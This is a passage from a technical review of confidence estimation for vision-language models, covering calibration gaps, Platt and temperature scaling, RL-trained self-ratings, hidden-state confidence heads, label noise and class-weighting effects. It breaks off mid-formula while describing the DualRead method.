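| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 56.2% | 86.0% | 29.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 60.5% | 94.3% | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.1% | 95.4% | 30.4 |
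| InternVL3-2B | 55.4% | 77.4% | 22.0 |
| InternVL3-8B | 61.8% | 81.1% | 19.2 |
| InternVL3-38B | 54.9% | 76.7% | 21.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 43.4% | 64.0% | 20.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 47.2% | 75.1% | 27.9 |

The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL was 9 points more accurate than the 2-billion-parameter version and 9 points more confident, so the gap between confidence and accuracy stayed the same. The gap was wider on open-ended questions than on yes/no questions.

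A model's self-rating can also depend little on the answer it is supposed to rate. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-VL-4B describe an image, reason about it, answer, and rate its confidence from 0 to 10. They then replaced the description, the reasoning or the answer with a different version, kept the rest, and compared the probabilities of the eleven possible ratings. Replacing the answer left these probabilities nearly unchanged in 58–72% of cases, compared with about 40% for the description and 18–23% for the reasoning, so the reasoning usually had some effect.

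Two good descriptions of an image deserve the same confidence, so an unchanged rating can be correct. Yang and colleagues therefore also planted errors, such as a false count in the description, an arithmetic mistake or a wrong final answer. Compared with a correct version, these errors lowered confidence by an average of only 0.059 on a scale from 0 to 1, and by 0.084 for Qwen3-VL-8B. Signs of doubt in the model's own text also had little effect. When the 4B model wrote something like "wait" or "let me recheck", its confidence changed by no more than 0.02 over the rest of the sentence in 78.5% of cases. Most of the questions in this study were mathematical, so the effect may differ on ordinary photographs.

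### Rescaling a single score

Overconfidence is easy to correct if some labelled answers are available. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one constant $T$ before converting them to probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j/T}}$$

A value of $T$ above 1 makes the probabilities more even. If the logit for "left" is 4 higher than the logit for "right", the probability of "left" is 0.98 at $T = 1$ and 0.73 at $T = 4$. Researchers choose the $T$ that makes the correct options in the labelled set as probable as possible. The most likely option stays the same, so the model's answers do not change.

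Platt scaling needs only a single score $s$ for each answer, so it also works on self-ratings and agreement:

$$q = \sigma(a s + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ are the ones that minimize the log loss on the labelled answers:

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[y_i \log q_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-q_i)\bigr]$$

Suppose a model rates every answer either 0.90 or 0.95, and 60% of the answers rated 0.90 and 75% of those rated 0.95 are correct. With $a = 13.9$ and $b = -12.1$, Platt scaling turns 0.90 into 0.60 and 0.95 into 0.75, and the scores are calibrated. But a wrong answer rated 0.95 still scores higher than a correct one rated 0.90.

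This holds for any data. If $a$ is positive, $\sigma(as+b)$ always increases with $s$, so $q_i > q_j$ exactly when $s_i > s_j$. AUROC, AUCPR and AURC therefore stay the same. (A negative $a$ would reverse the order, which makes sense only if the original score ranked answers worse than guessing.)

Temperature scaling also preserves the order of answers by confidence when every question has two options. With more options, it can reorder answers slightly, because the result also depends on how the remaining probability is spread. For example, an answer with probability 0.62 on a four-option question, with the rest shared equally, initially ranks above an answer with probability 0.60 on a two-option question. At $T = 2$, these probabilities become 0.42 and 0.55, so the second answer ranks higher. Such changes are a side effect of fitting one constant to all questions, and the method does not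 ensure that they improve the ranking.

In the medical results of Byun and colleagues, Platt scaling reduced the average ECE of self-ratings from 0.243 to 0.038 on yes/no questions and from 0.419 to 0.042 on open ones, for the three models with 7 to 8 billion weights. No change of prompt reduced ECE nearly as much. But Platt scaling left the AUROC of every score unchanged. For agreement on yes/no questions, Qwen3-VL-8B had an AUROC of 0.551 both before and after scaling, so its calibrated scores were still almost useless for finding mistakes.

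### Combining several signals

A second signal can change the order, because two answers with the same confidence may differ on it. Byun and colleagues use a measure of whether the answer depends on the image. The model answers ten times with the original image and ten times with a slightly altered one. After grouping the answers by meaning, an existing method called VASE contrasts the two sets and computes an entropy $h$ from the result. A high $h$ suggests that the model is inventing its answer. A version of Platt scaling with two inputs then combines $h$ with the original confidence $c$:

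$$q = \sigma(a c + b h + d)$$

In all 160 fits, $a$ was zero or positive and $b$ was zero or negative, so a higher $h$ never raised the score. Across the eight models, average AUROC rose by 5.3 points overall and by 7.3 points on open questions. The gain was largest for self-ratings on open questions, at 10.1 points, probably because they had the most room for improvement. Calibration was about as good as with ordinary Platt scaling. With 10 to 25 labels, the method achieved most of its benefit, and using more than about 200 added little.

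The main drawback is that the model must generate twenty extra answers per question. On yes/no questions, these answers were also less useful than the difference between the "yes" and "no" logits, which the model computes anyway. When Byun and colleagues replaced $h$ with this difference, AUROC rose by a further 15 points for Qwen3-VL-8B and 6 points for InternVL3-8B.

Dang and colleagues take this idea further with a small classifier that reads five output scores and leaves the LVLM frozen. The first two inputs are the probability $p$ of the chosen option and the model's self-rating $r$ for it. The third measures how closely these agree, $\exp(-(p-r)^2/\tau)$, where $\tau$ sets how quickly agreement falls off. The others are the margin and the negative entropy. The classifier converts the first three to log-odds, $\log\frac{v}{1-v}$, which spreads out values close to 0 and 1. It then computes

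$$q = \sigma\!\left(b + \sum_{j=1}^{5} w_j \phi_j\right), \qquad w_j \ge 0$$

where $\phi_j$ are the five inputs. The weights cannot be negative, so raising any one input never lowers the score. With only the first input, the formula reduces to Platt scaling. A final step shifts $b$ until the average score equals the model's accuracy on labelled questions, which leaves the order unchanged.

The classifier has six parameters and needs only text and token probabilities, so it also works with commercial models that provide them. Dang and colleagues tested it on seven models, including GPT-4o, and six multiple-choice benchmarks. ECE fell in most cases, often by a lot, but the effect on ranking was mixed. On MMMU-Pro, the ECE of InternVL3.5-8B fell from 0.419 for its self-ratings to 0.024, but its AUROC also fell, from 0.704 to 0.605. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the same benchmark, the better-calibrated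 of the two original scores had an ECE of 0.355. The classifier reduced this to 0.106, but its AUROC of 0.721 was no better than that of the self-ratings alone.

The drop for InternVL3.5-8B is surprising because its option probabilities ranked answers no better than chance on MMMU-Pro, and a well-fitted classifier should have learned to ignore them. The labelled questions may have been too few, or too different from the test questions, for even a six-parameter classifier to learn this.

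### Training the model to rate itself

Xiao and colleagues retrain the LVLM so that its self-ratings become more accurate. Their model describes what it sees, reasons, answers, and then gives separate confidence ratings for its vision and its reasoning, $c_v$ and $c_r$, each from 0 to 10 and rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The overall confidence is their harmonic mean:

$$\Phi = \frac{2 c_v c_r}{c_v + c_r}$$

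The lower rating has more influence on the overall confidence, because sound reasoning from a misread image should not lead to high confidence. If the model rates its vision 0.2 and its reasoning 0.9, the overall confidence is 0.33, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.55.

Training uses reinforcement learning. The model writes eight responses to each question, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The reward for a response is

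$$R = y - 2(\Phi - y)^2 - 0.4\,(c_v - \tilde S)^2$$

where $y$ is the correctness label. The first term rewards correct answers. The second is a Brier penalty on the overall confidence. The third compares the vision rating with $\tilde S$, an automatic estimate of how well the model has seen the image, because the training data contains no labels for this.

Xiao and colleagues compute the estimate by hiding 80% of the image's patches and measuring how much this changes the model's token probabilities for its own description, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence $D$. They also measure the average entropy $H$ of those tokens with the full image. The estimate is $S = \log D - \log H$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. It is high when the description depends on the image and the model predicts its words with little uncertainty. When a response gets a below-average reward, the training also penalizes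 the most visually uncertain words in its description slightly more than the rest.

After training, the average ECE of Qwen3-VL-4B on thirteen benchmarks fell from 0.421 to 0.098, and its AUROC rose from 0.524 to 0.763. For the 8B model, the ECE fell from 0.401 to 0.071 and the AUROC rose from 0.553 to 0.764. The comparison with the untrained models may overstate the method's benefit. On the geometry benchmark Geo3K, the untrained 4B model answered 51.4% of questions correctly but had an ECE of 0.773. Full confidence in every answer would have given an ECE of 0.486, which means many correct answers must have had very low confidence scores, perhaps because ratings were missing or badly formatted.

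A fairer comparison is with RLCR, a similar training method that uses a single confidence rating. It gave the 4B model an ECE of 0.167 and an AUROC of 0.694. Asking for two ratings without the visual reward made almost no difference, with an ECE of 0.164 and an AUROC of 0.682. Adding the visual reward brought these to 0.121 and 0.751, so most of the improvement in ranking comes from the visual signal rather than from splitting the rating. Calibration remained difficult on MMMU-Pro, with an ECE of 0.335 for the 4B model and 0.220 for the 8B model.

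Training took about 240 hours of computing on H200 graphics processors for the 4B model and 1,900 for the 30B model.

The trained model's confidence drops sharply when the image is missing. When Xiao and colleagues removed the images from DynaMath, a set of visual mathematics problems, the trained 4B model's average confidence fell from 0.834 to 0.218. The untrained model's fell only from 0.926 to 0.698, and the RLCR model's from 0.937 to 0.532.

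After training, however, the ratings depend less on what the model writes. Yang and colleagues found that replacing the trained 4B model's description of the image left its confidence nearly unchanged in 82–90% of cases, compared with about 40% before training. When they blocked the model's access to everything it had written before the rating, the untrained model's confidence fell by an average of 0.043, while the trained model's rose by 0.012. The model never encountered this situation in training, so the small rise means little by itself, but a model that relied on its written reasoning should have lost confidence.

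These findings are compatible, since a rating can depend on the image and the question without depending on the model's description of them. The trained ratings are still much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But a high vision rating is not evidence that the model has checked its description, because a false detail there may barely affect the rating.

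## How a confidence head is trained

Training a confidence head takes much less computation than retraining an LVLM to rate itself, because the large model only has to run once on each question. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) trained a head for Gemma-2-2B, a text-only model with about 2 billion weights. Running the model on 98,791 questions took six hours on a GPU, and fitting the head to the saved hidden states took less than two minutes on an ordinary CPU.

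### The procedure

The starting point is a frozen model and a set of questions with reference answers.

1. Split the questions into a training set and a validation set, and keep a separate test set.
2. Run the frozen model on each question $i$ and save its answer.
3. Compare the answer with the reference answer and record the correctness label $y_i$.
4. Save one hidden state $h_i$ from the run, such as the final-layer state at the last token of the prompt.
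5. Give the head $g$ random weights, then adjust them step by step so that the scores $\sigma(g(h_i))$ move closer to the labels $y_i$ on the training set.
6. Score the validation questions at regular intervals, stop when the results no longer improve, and keep the best version of the head.
7. For a new question, run the model, take the hidden state from the same layer and position, and report $\sigma(g(h))$ as the confidence.

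If Qwen3-VL-8B answers "left" to the horse question, the answer matches the reference, so the label is 1. The training example pairs that label with a vector of 4,096 numbers. The head does not receive the photograph or the words of the question.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues used 20,000 GQA questions for training and 5,000 for validation in *Grounded or Guessing?*. The 20,000 vectors from Qwen3-VL-8B take up about 330 megabytes, so researchers can train hundreds of heads on them without running the LVLM again. The LVLMs always picked the most likely next token, so each question had one fixed answer and one label. With random sampling, the same state saved before the answer could be followed by a correct answer in one run and a wrong one in the next.

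The simplest head is linear:

$$\hat p = \sigma(u^\top z + b), \qquad z_j = \frac{h_j - \mu_j}{s_j}$$

Here $\mu_j$ and $s_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of the state's $j$-th number over the training set. This rescaling puts the numbers on a similar scale. The hidden state of Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 numbers, so the head has 2,305 parameters: 2,304 weights in $u$ and one bias $b$. The same head for Qwen3-VL-8B would have 4,097 parameters.

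Many heads are small neural networks instead. One common design passes the state through layers of 256, 128 and 64 units before the single output. For Qwen3-VL-8B, this network has 1,090,049 parameters, 96% of them in the first layer.

A network with a million parameters can memorize 20,000 labels, so the validation set matters. Even the linear head of Alves and Vermeersch did best on held-out data after 10 passes through the training set, and training stopped after 30. Khanmohammadi and colleagues stop training after 20 validation checks without improvement in their weighted sum of AUROC and calibration. For their own head, they also run an automated search over 50 combinations of depth, width and training settings for each LVLM, and repeat the search with five random seeds. Their validation questions all come from GQA, so the search favours heads that work on everyday photographs, whether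 or not they also work on medical scans.

### Grading the answers

A head can only be as good as its correctness labels. Exact text matching is too strict for most questions because it treats "left" and "to the left of the person" as different answers. Khanmohammadi and colleagues therefore use GPT-5-mini as a judge. It receives the image, the question, the reference answer and the LVLM's answer, and outputs "yes" or "no". They instruct it to accept different wordings with the same meaning. They also use the judge for multiple-choice questions, so that the same grading rules apply however an LVLM formats its answer.

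To check the judge, one of the researchers graded 350 answers without seeing its decisions. The sample had 50 answers from each test set, half of which the judge had accepted. Two answers had no clear verdict. The researcher's grades matched the judge's on 342 of the other 348 (98.3%), including every answer from GQA, POPE, GMAI-MMBench and the four-option version of MMMU-Pro.

The six disagreements split evenly between answers that only the judge accepted and answers that only the person accepted. But all three on MME-Finance were answers that only the person accepted, and both on the ten-option version of MMMU-Pro were answers that only the judge accepted. These are too few to establish a bias, but they are a reason to check more of the financial labels by hand.

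The audit is also weaker evidence for the accuracy of the training labels than the 98.3% suggests. The training labels all come from GQA, and although the person and the judge agreed on all 50 GQA answers in the audit, the true disagreement rate could still be as high as about 6%. Both used the same reference answers, so the audit could not detect mistakes in those.

Alves and Vermeersch grade answers with fixed rules instead of a judge. Most of their questions come from SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase in a given passage. An answer counts as correct if it contains a reference answer without being much longer, or if its words overlap closely enough with one. These rules take little compute and are easy to reproduce, but the grade depends on how many reference answers a question has. The same validation answers were 81% correct when graded against all available references and 74% when graded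 against only one.

### What label errors do to the head

Suppose the grader flips a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels at random. An answer with a true chance $p$ of being correct then gets the label 1 with probability

$$p' = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,p$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, a chance of 0.95 becomes 0.905 and a chance of 0.20 becomes 0.23. A head that fits these labels perfectly gives scores that are too close to 0.5, but it still ranks the answers correctly. In practice, the head also needs more examples to find the pattern because of the noise.

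A grader may instead err in one direction. If it rejects a share $\delta$ of the correct answers at random and makes no other mistakes, then $p' = (1-\delta)\,p$, so all the scores are too low but their order is again unchanged. In the SQuAD figures, accuracy falls from 81% to 74% with a single reference, which corresponds to a $\delta$ of about 0.09.

Systematic labeling errors do more damage than random ones. If a judge tends to wrongly reject long answers, and the hidden state indicates that a long answer is coming, the head learns to give those questions low scores, which changes how the answers rank by confidence. Testing on labels from the same judge would not reveal the problem, because those labels contain the same mistakes. A sample of test answers graded by people could reveal it.

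### Class weights and the shift they cause

Qwen3-VL-8B answered 15,495 of the 20,000 GQA training questions correctly and 4,505 incorrectly. Researchers often compensate for such an imbalance by giving correct answers a weight $w$ in the log loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[w\,y_i \log q_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-q_i)\bigr]$$

The usual choice is $w = n_-/n_+$, the number of wrong answers divided by the number of correct ones. Both groups then have the same total weight.

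This changes what the scores mean. Consider all the answers with the same true chance $p$ of being correct. If the head gives them the score $q$, their expected loss is

$$L(q) = -w\,p\log q - (1-p)\log(1-q)$$

The loss is lowest where its derivative is zero:

$$-\frac{wp}{q} + \frac{1-p}{1-q} = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad q^* = \frac{wp}{wp + 1 - p}$$

Without weighting, $w = 1$ and the best score is $p$ itself. For a model that is right 80% of the time, $w = 0.2/0.8 = 0.25$. An answer with $p = 0.8$ then gets a score of $0.2/(0.2 + 0.2) = 0.5$, even though the head fits perfectly.

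The shift is simpler in log-odds. Dividing $q^*$ by $1-q^*$ gives $wp/(1-p)$, and taking logarithms gives

$$\log\frac{q^*}{1-q^*} = \log\frac{p}{1-p} + \log w$$

Class weighting therefore adds the same constant, $\log w$, to the log-odds of every answer. In the example, $\log 0.25 = -1.386$, which cancels the log-odds of a 0.8 probability. With the usual choice of $w$, an answer scores 0.5 when its chance of being correct equals the model's accuracy on the training questions. A score above 0.5 means only that the answer is more likely to be correct than the model's average answer.

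The size of the shift depends on the LVLM. The table applies the formula to the training accuracies in *Grounded or Guessing?*.

| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Weight $w$ | Best score for an answer with an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 79.2% | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 77.5% | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 75.8% | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 65.6% | 0.52 | 0.68 |
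| DeepSeek-VL2 | 64.4% | 0.55 | 0.69 |

Temperature scaling cannot undo this because it divides the log-odds by a constant, which leaves log-odds of 0, and so a score of 0.5, unchanged at every temperature. Adding a bias of $-\log w$ to the head's output corrects the score, turning the 0.5 in the example back into 0.8. This needs no new labels because $w$ is known from training. Platt scaling also has a bias, so it can learn the correction from labelled answers.

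Another solution is to leave out the weight. The ordinary log loss is lowest at $q = p$ however common correct answers are. Weighting can help if wrong answers are so rare that the head barely learns from them, and it makes 0.5 a more useful cutoff for separating right answers from wrong ones. If people will read the scores of a head trained with the weight as probabilities, the scores need to be corrected after training.

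### What published heads do about the shift

All five trained heads in *Grounded or Guessing?* use $w = n_-/n_+$. Khanmohammadi and colleagues do not add $-\log w$ to the output of their own head, but they work against the shift in two other ways. They choose among versions of a head partly by ECE, although this cannot remove a shift that all versions share. They also add a Brier penalty to the loss, with an average weight between 0.16 and 0.35 depending on the LVLM.

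The penalty corrects only part of the shift. For $p = 0.8$ and $w = 0.25$, adding a Brier penalty with a weight of 0.25 to the log loss moves the best score from 0.50 to about 0.57. This calculation omits another term in their loss, which compares the real image with a blank one. In their tests, removing the penalty raised average ECE from 7.1% to 8.5%.

In their tests, answers that the head scored between 0.2 and 0.4 were correct 42.1% of the time, so these scores were too low, as weighting predicts. But when they removed the blank-image term, answers with scores around 0.75 were correct only 64% of the time, whereas weighting predicts an accuracy above 75%. Other errors must have had a larger effect, probably because most of the test benchmarks are harder than GQA. Correcting the weighting alone could have made the high scores even more overconfident on that test set.

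The shift is easier to see in the linear head of Alves and Vermeersch, because its main test questions come from the same datasets as its training questions. About 75% of the training answers were correct, so $w$ was about 1/3. The scores on the test questions were far too low, with an ECE of 0.22.

Weighting explains only part of this, since it lowers the score of an answer with a 95% chance of being correct to 0.86. The other cause is grading, because each training question had a single reference answer while the test questions often had several. If missing references affect all correct answers equally, strict grading first lowers 0.95 to about 0.87, and weighting then lowers it to about 0.69. Alves and Vermeersch confirmed that grading played a part by grading the test answers against a single reference, which reduced the miscalibration term of the Brier score from 0.07 to 0.03.

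Platt scaling corrected both problems. It reduced the ECE from 0.22 to 0.006 and the Brier score from 0.16 to 0.09, and left the AUROC at 0.88. Before scaling, answers that scored 0.53 or higher made up 62% of the total and were 95% correct, though a user could easily have read a score of 0.53 as a roughly even chance of being correct.

### Early selectors for visual question answering

Before today's LVLMs existed, Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues trained similar classifiers on four frozen models that answer short questions about photographs (*Reliable Visual Question Answering*, 2022). Their classifier, called Selector, is a small network that takes as input the model's answer probabilities and its internal vectors for the image, the question and the two combined. They trained it on 86,000 VQAv2 questions that the models had not been trained on, and tested it on 106,000 others.

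The most accurate of the four models, CLIP-ViL, answered 70% of the questions correctly. Using its own top probability as the confidence, it could answer 6.8% of the questions at an error rate of 1%. Selector raised this to 15.7%, and a perfect ranking would have raised it to 65.7%. At an error rate of 20%, Selector's gain was less than half a percentage point, so it helped mainly users who tolerate very few errors.

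The form of the labels made a large difference. VQAv2 has ten human answers per question, and a model's answer earns partial credit if only one, two or three people gave it. Training Selector to predict this credit, instead of whether the answer was right or wrong, raised coverage at 1% risk from 6.5% to 12.9% on validation questions. Changes to the network mattered less. Simplifying it could hurt performance, but making it more complex did not reliably help.

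Whitehead and colleagues also manually checked the accepted answers that counted as wrong under a heavy penalty for errors. Most really were wrong, and removing the unfair penalties did not change which methods scored best.

Selector did less well on calibration. Mozaffari, Sapkota and Yu (*GLEN*, 2025) found that it reduced ECE only from 0.14 to 0.11 for one of the four models and from 0.19 to 0.16 for another. They also object that Selector needs a separate labelled dataset.

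The head needs a separate dataset because a model that has memorized its training questions answers most of them correctly, leaving too few examples of the mistakes it will make on new ones. Dancette, Whitehead and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Improving Selective Visual Question Answering by Learning from Your Peers* with CLIP-ViL, which scored 87% on its training questions and 71% on new ones. When they trained Selector on the model's own training data, coverage at 1% risk was 6.5%, little better than the 5.5% from the model's probabilities.

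Their solution is to split the training data into ten parts and produce the labels with ten additional models, each trained on nine of the parts. Each model then answers the questions in the part it was not trained on, and its results become the correctness labels for those questions. Selector learns from these labels but takes as input the internal vectors of the main model, which was trained on all ten parts. For CLIP-ViL, this raised coverage from 6.5% to 18.4%.

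The LVLMs in *Grounded or Guessing?* show little sign of this problem. They were only 0.7 to 2.3 percentage points more accurate on the GQA training questions than on the validation questions. The small gap doesn't rule the problem out, because the LVLMs may have seen both sets during their own training.

Dancette and colleagues also measured how much data Selector needs. For the OFA-Base model, coverage at 1% risk was 22.6% with 5% of their data (somewhat under 30,000 questions), 26.0% with a quarter of it, and 27.7% with all of it. Khanmohammadi and colleagues use 20,000 questions, fewer than the smallest of these sets, so their heads might also improve with more labels.

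Finally, they tested Selector on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar questions. The unfamiliar ones came from AdVQA, a dataset of questions that people wrote to be difficult for existing models. With the larger OFA-Large model and only familiar questions, coverage at 1% risk was 16.3% using the model's own probabilities and 32.9% using Selector. When 10% of the questions came from AdVQA, coverage fell to 1.3% with the probabilities and 25.4% with Selector. When two thirds came from AdVQA, the model could answer only about 10% of the questions with Selector and less than 2% with the probabilities, even at a 5% error rate.

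### P(IK) and SAPLMA

Two methods for text-only models became the standard comparisons for LVLM heads. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced one of them, P(IK), short for "the probability that I know". P(IK) adds an output to the language model that estimates, before the model answers, whether it will answer correctly. Training uses this output only at the last token of the question. Kadavath and colleagues also tried training the model to write its confidence as a percentage, but early experiments showed no major gain.

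Azaria and Mitchell introduced SAPLMA in 2023 to predict whether a written statement is true. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), they fed true and false statements to two language models with about 7 billion weights each and trained a network with layers of 256, 128 and 64 units on the hidden states. They trained on five topics and tested on another so the network could not rely on facts about a particular topic. SAPLMA's labels describe the truth of given statements, while a confidence head needs labels for the model's own answers.

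Khanmohammadi and colleagues adapted both methods to frozen LVLMs. Their version of P(IK) is a small network that reads the final-layer state at the end of the prompt. SAPLMA needed a larger change, because an LVLM's answer, such as "red", often can't be judged without the question and the image. Their version of SAPLMA runs the LVLM on the image, question and answer together and reads the state at the end of the answer.

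P(IK), which reads the state before the answer, had an average AUROC of 76.6% across the five LVLMs, compared with 72.9% for SAPLMA. The difference may be partly due to tuning rather than to when the state is read, because the researchers searched for the best network size and training settings for P(IK), as they did for their own head, but kept SAPLMA's published design.

### How far a linear head gets

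Alves and Vermeersch kept their head linear so that they could attribute its performance to the information in the hidden state rather than to a powerful classifier. They trained it on 74,873 labelled answers, nearly four times as many as *Grounded or Guessing?* used for its LVLM heads. Like SAPLMA, the head reads the hidden state at the end of the answer.

The head's AUROC is 0.88, compared with 0.80 for the average probability of the answer's tokens and 0.57 for the model's self-ratings. A user who wants 95% of the accepted answers to be correct could accept 62.1% of the answers using the head and 15.4% using the token probabilities. The head's AUROC stayed between 0.87 and 0.88 across 100 training runs from different random starting points.

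The 0.88 is not directly comparable with the results for LVLM heads, which are mostly tested on unfamiliar benchmarks. It also mainly reflects performance on SQuAD, which supplies 98.5% of the test answers. The other 164 come from TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions and gives the model no passage to consult. The head's AUROC on these was 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.70).

### Who can train one

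Customers of a closed model cannot read its hidden states, so only the company that holds the weights could train a confidence head for it and offer them the scores.

Alves and Vermeersch tested a substitute that needs only text. A separate language model converts the passage, the question and the answer into vectors, and an ordinary classifier learns from these whether the answer is correct. The method's AUROC was 0.80, the same as that of the token probabilities, which some commercial services do not provide. At the 95% accuracy target, the best version could accept 22.7% of the answers, about a third as many as the head that reads hidden states.

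## Which hidden state the head reads

Most confidence heads read only one of the thousands of hidden states that an LVLM computes before it answers, so researchers have to choose a position and a layer. It is not obvious why any of these states should contain evidence of a mistake that doesn't show in the model's answer.

### Why a state can reveal an error

A hidden state can contain a fact that the model's answer doesn't reflect. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) used 197 pairs of pictures, such as an ordinary ostrich and one edited to have three legs. Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted correctly in 138 of the ordinary pictures but only 6 of the edited ones, where it usually gave the familiar number. The researchers trained a small network at each layer to read the count from the state at the last token of the prompt. In 49.8% of the cases where the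 model gave the familiar number, the network at some middle layer put more than half of its probability on the true count. For the 7B version, the figure was 62.5%. In later layers, the familiar number became more probable than the true count.

*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) describes a similar pattern with pictures such as a blue banana. When models wrongly answered "yellow", their hidden states still differed from those for a yellow banana almost as much as when they answered "blue". The size of this difference barely predicted which answers would be right (AUROC 0.528). Models were usually right when the visual answer clearly led at the final layer. A head therefore has to detect which of the two answers is ahead, because the hidden states often contain the visual fact even when the model answers wrongly.

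Hidden states can also reflect missing information. *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?* (2025) compares runs where a model only sees an image of an entity with runs where the text also names it. When the model failed to connect the image with what it had learned about the entity, its late hidden states were less similar to those from runs that included the name.

A head may also predict mistakes by recognizing the kinds of questions the model usually gets wrong, such as counting small objects. The hidden state then only needs to contain information about the kind of question, not about the mistake itself. A head that works this way can do well on familiar questions and fail on new ones.

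### Eight models, five depths

Kogilathota and colleagues compared several places to read. They gave eight LVLMs 10,000 questions from six benchmarks, about two thirds of them yes/no questions, and had GPT-4 mark the answers that invented something or contradicted the reference. On a sample of 200 answers, GPT-4 agreed with the consensus of three people 97% of the time. The researchers then trained separate heads on three inputs, all of which exist before the model writes anything:

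- the average of the vision encoder's patch vectors;
- the state at the last image token;
- the state at the last token of the prompt.

With states from the final layer, the average AUROC was 0.87 for the last prompt token and 0.69 for both the encoder vectors and the image token. Only the last prompt token's state can combine the image with the question, which would explain why it works best. The other two give the head information about the image alone.

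The researchers read the token states at five depths. The table gives the AUROC for the last prompt token at each depth, with the encoder's AUROC for comparison.

| Model | Encoder | First layer | 1/4 depth | 1/2 depth | 3/4 depth | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.674 | 0.717 | 0.812 | 0.925 | 0.932 | 0.935 |
| Molmo-7B | 0.683 | 0.768 | 0.859 | 0.937 | 0.935 | 0.919 |
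| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.787 | 0.861 | 0.886 | 0.879 | 0.922 | 0.915 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 0.770 | 0.862 | 0.830 | 0.926 | 0.918 | 0.896 |
| Phi-4-VL | 0.617 | 0.863 | 0.864 | 0.907 | 0.931 | 0.903 |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 0.724 | 0.504 | 0.897 | 0.906 | 0.927 | 0.901 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 0.611 | 0.500 | 0.845 | 0.905 | 0.905 | 0.903 |
| FastVLM-7B | 0.683 | 0.672 | 0.662 | 0.614 | 0.648 | 0.614 |

Gemma-3-12B improves at every step, from 0.717 to 0.935. The other seven all do better at three quarters of the depth than at the final layer, and the average over all eight models falls from 0.889 to 0.873 between those two points. Kogilathota and colleagues suggest that the last layers specialize in choosing the next token and lose some other information. This average drop is small, so the final layer is a reasonable default, but a user with labelled questions should try a few earlier layers.

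FastVLM-7B is the exception. Results from its last prompt token get worse with depth, and its best result, 0.709, comes from the image token at half depth. The researchers suspect that this model combines image and text more weakly, but an error in locating the right token would produce much the same pattern.

The first-layer results for Qwen2.5-VL, Llama-3.2 and Phi-4-VL are suspiciously good. After one layer, a hidden state can combine little information from the image and the question, let alone encode an answer. Heads that reach 0.86 at this layer probably rely on the type of question.

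A high AUROC also leaves many false alarms when errors are rare, and only about one answer in ten was wrong here. At the threshold that best balanced missed errors against false alarms, the final-layer heads (excluding FastVLM's) caught 57–80% of the wrong answers, but only about half of the answers they flagged were wrong. The researchers chose these thresholds using the test questions, so results on new questions would probably be somewhat worse.

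### The same benchmarks in training and test

Kogilathota and colleagues put 80% of the questions in the training set and tested on the other 20%, so all six benchmarks appear in both. They report no test of a head on a benchmark left out of training, in either the paper or its appendices. The 0.87 therefore measures how well a head works on new questions from the benchmarks it was trained on, not how well it transfers to other benchmarks.

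Pooling the benchmarks probably inflates the figure as well. The researchers sorted the questions into eight subject areas, and the average AUROC within each area was below 0.873. It was 0.863 for questions about attributes such as colour and 0.694 for those about famous people, landmarks and general knowledge.

For questions about time and video, the AUROC was 0.456. The models got 46.9% of these questions wrong, more than in any other area, so the head failed where users would need it most. But the whole set has only 170 such questions, which leaves about 34 for testing. With so few, a score that carries no information could easily have an AUROC anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7 for a single model. The result gives no sign that the heads work on these questions, but it does not show that they do worse than guessing.

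In *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer*, Dai, Wang and Xie (2026) ran a test in which recognizing the kind of question helps much less. Each question shows a grid of cards with prices, weights and other facts, and asks for a set of items that satisfies several rules. They trained linear heads on the last prompt token, separately for each number of cards. With eight cards, the AUROC for four models was between 0.521 and 0.611, far below the 0.87 on mixed benchmarks.

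The test is also hard because each head had at most 50 correct answers to learn from, since the models solved only about 6–13% of the 400 eight-card questions. More data might help, but the gap suggests that heads are much better at telling hard questions from easy ones than at picking out the failures among questions of similar difficulty.

### Reading before and after the answer

In their DualRead method, Xie and colleagues combine a hidden state from before the answer with states from after it. They retrain two small models, Qwen3-VL-2B and the medical model MedGemma-1.5-4B, on SLAKE with reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers, and then freeze them. Each frozen model writes brief reasoning, an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers then run the image, question and finished response through the same model again and save the final-layer states.

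A small network reads the hidden state at the last prompt token and outputs log-odds $\ell_{\text{pre}}$ that the answer will be correct. A linear head reads the state at the end of the answer and outputs $\ell_{\text{state}}$.

The method then checks the answer against the image. The states at the image tokens contain no information about the question or the answer, so the method weights them by their similarity to the answer. Let $a$ be the average state over the answer's tokens, and $v_j$ the state at image token $j$. The weights and the weighted sum are

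$$\alpha_j = \frac{\exp(\cos(a, v_j)/\kappa)}{\sum_k \exp(\cos(a, v_k)/\kappa)}, \qquad e = \sum_j \alpha_j v_j$$

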